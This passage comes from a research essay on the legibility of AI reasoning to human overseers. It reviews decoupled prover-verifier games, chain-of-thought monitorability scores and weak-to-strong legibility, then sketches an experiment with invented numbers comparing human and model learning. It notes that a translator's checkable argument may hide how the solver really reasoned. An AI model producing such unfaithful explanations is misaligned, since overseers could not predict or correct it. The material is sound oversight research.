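Later research has tried to avoid the legibility tax. *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that the game's basic protocol has important theoretical limitations. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps the game but splits the prover's job in two, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A *solver* learns only to get correct answers. A *translator* then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer.

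On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the translator 56.9%, a model trained on the ordinary game 22.3%, and the untrained model 9.6%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly for another reason, since its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. They did not have people judge the solutions, and observed only that the translations became shorter and better structured.

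The translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not necessarily its reasoning, so a reader may learn a good argument that is unrelated to how the solver found the answer. That argument is enough to check the answer, but it may not be enough for an observer trying to predict what the solver will do next.

Other researchers measure whether people can follow the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores this text from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether someone with the same language skills as the user can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text includes all the steps the user would need to reach the answer. A clear account of confused reasoning can score highly on legibility.

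*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish such legibility scores, with a language model as the grader. The grader would be calibrated against human ratings, using tasks that the model solves. So even a measure of what people can follow would rely on an AI observer in practice. Calibration makes this reasonable for text similar to what people rated, but it is uncertain whether the grader would still match people on reasoning unlike anything in that sample. The same uncertainty applies to models that judge what people find interesting.

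*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closest to testing learnability. It gives weaker models longer and longer opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and measures whether their accuracy improves. In its main example, Kimi-K2's reasoning is thorough but repetitive, while that of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 is less repetitive but helps weaker models less. The test covers one solution at a time and uses no human readers, but the same idea would work for a sequence of artifacts and for people.

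### A test for the gap between observers

The following test is an original sketch with invented numbers. Suppose that an AI system has written 40 research papers, each building on earlier ones. The experimenter sets aside the last 10 and randomly divides the human participants into two groups. One group studies the first 10 papers and the other studies the first 30. Both groups answer multiple-choice questions about the 10 held-out papers, such as which of four results a paper reports. The loss is the percentage of wrong answers, and guessing would give a loss of 75%. Separate copies of a model take the same test with either the first 10 or the first 30 papers in their prompts.

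For each kind of observer $O$, the improvement is the loss after the short history minus the loss after the long one:

$$G_O=\ell_O(10)-\ell_O(30)$$

The gap between the model and people is $G_{\text{model}}-G_{\text{people}}$.

| Observer | Errors after 10 papers | Errors after 30 papers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Specialists, 4 hours of study | 62% | 61% | 1 point |
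| Specialists, 40 hours | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Students, 40 hours | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
| Specialists, 40 hours, explainer during study and test | 58% | 32% | 26 points |
| Specialists, 40 hours, explainer during study only | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

With four hours of study, specialists seem to have stopped learning from the system, and the gap is 29 points. With 40 hours, they are clearly still learning, and the gap is 18 points. Part of the difference comes from the design, since four hours allows 24 minutes per paper for the short history but only 8 for the long one. Giving both groups the same time per paper would remove that handicap but give the long-history group three times as much study time. Experimenters can reasonably choose either, but they have to choose before seeing the results.

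Expertise matters just as much. The students perform close to chance after either history, so an experiment with only students would suggest that people can't learn from the papers at all.

The last two rows cover specialists who use an AI explainer. When they have it throughout, they improve by 26 points, nearly as much as the model. When they study with it but take the test alone, they improve by 16, 4 more than specialists who never had it. So in this invented case the explainer does teach people something, but 10 of the 26 points depend on having it during the test.

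The choice of loss could reverse the result. Specialists might do almost as well as the model if the questions covered only each paper's main result, but the model's memory would give it a large advantage if they covered every technical detail. The experimenter should therefore fix the types of question in advance and have people write the questions, because a model's questions might favour the details that models tend to pick out. An overseer would also want questions about how each result could be used, since people might follow the methods but miss the dangers.

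Improvements can also mislead when observers start with different error rates. A model already trained on the field might go from 10% errors to 5%, an improvement of only 5 points. The specialists' 12-point improvement would make them look like the better learners, although the model made fewer errors at every stage. The results should therefore include the error rates as well as the gap. The papers should also be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise it may have memorized the answers.

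The hardest finding to establish would be that people have stopped learning. Suppose each group had 20 people and individual error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for an improvement of 1 point would then run from about −9 to +11, which is consistent with people learning almost as much as the 40-hour specialists did. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 190 people per group, and many research fields don't have that many specialists.
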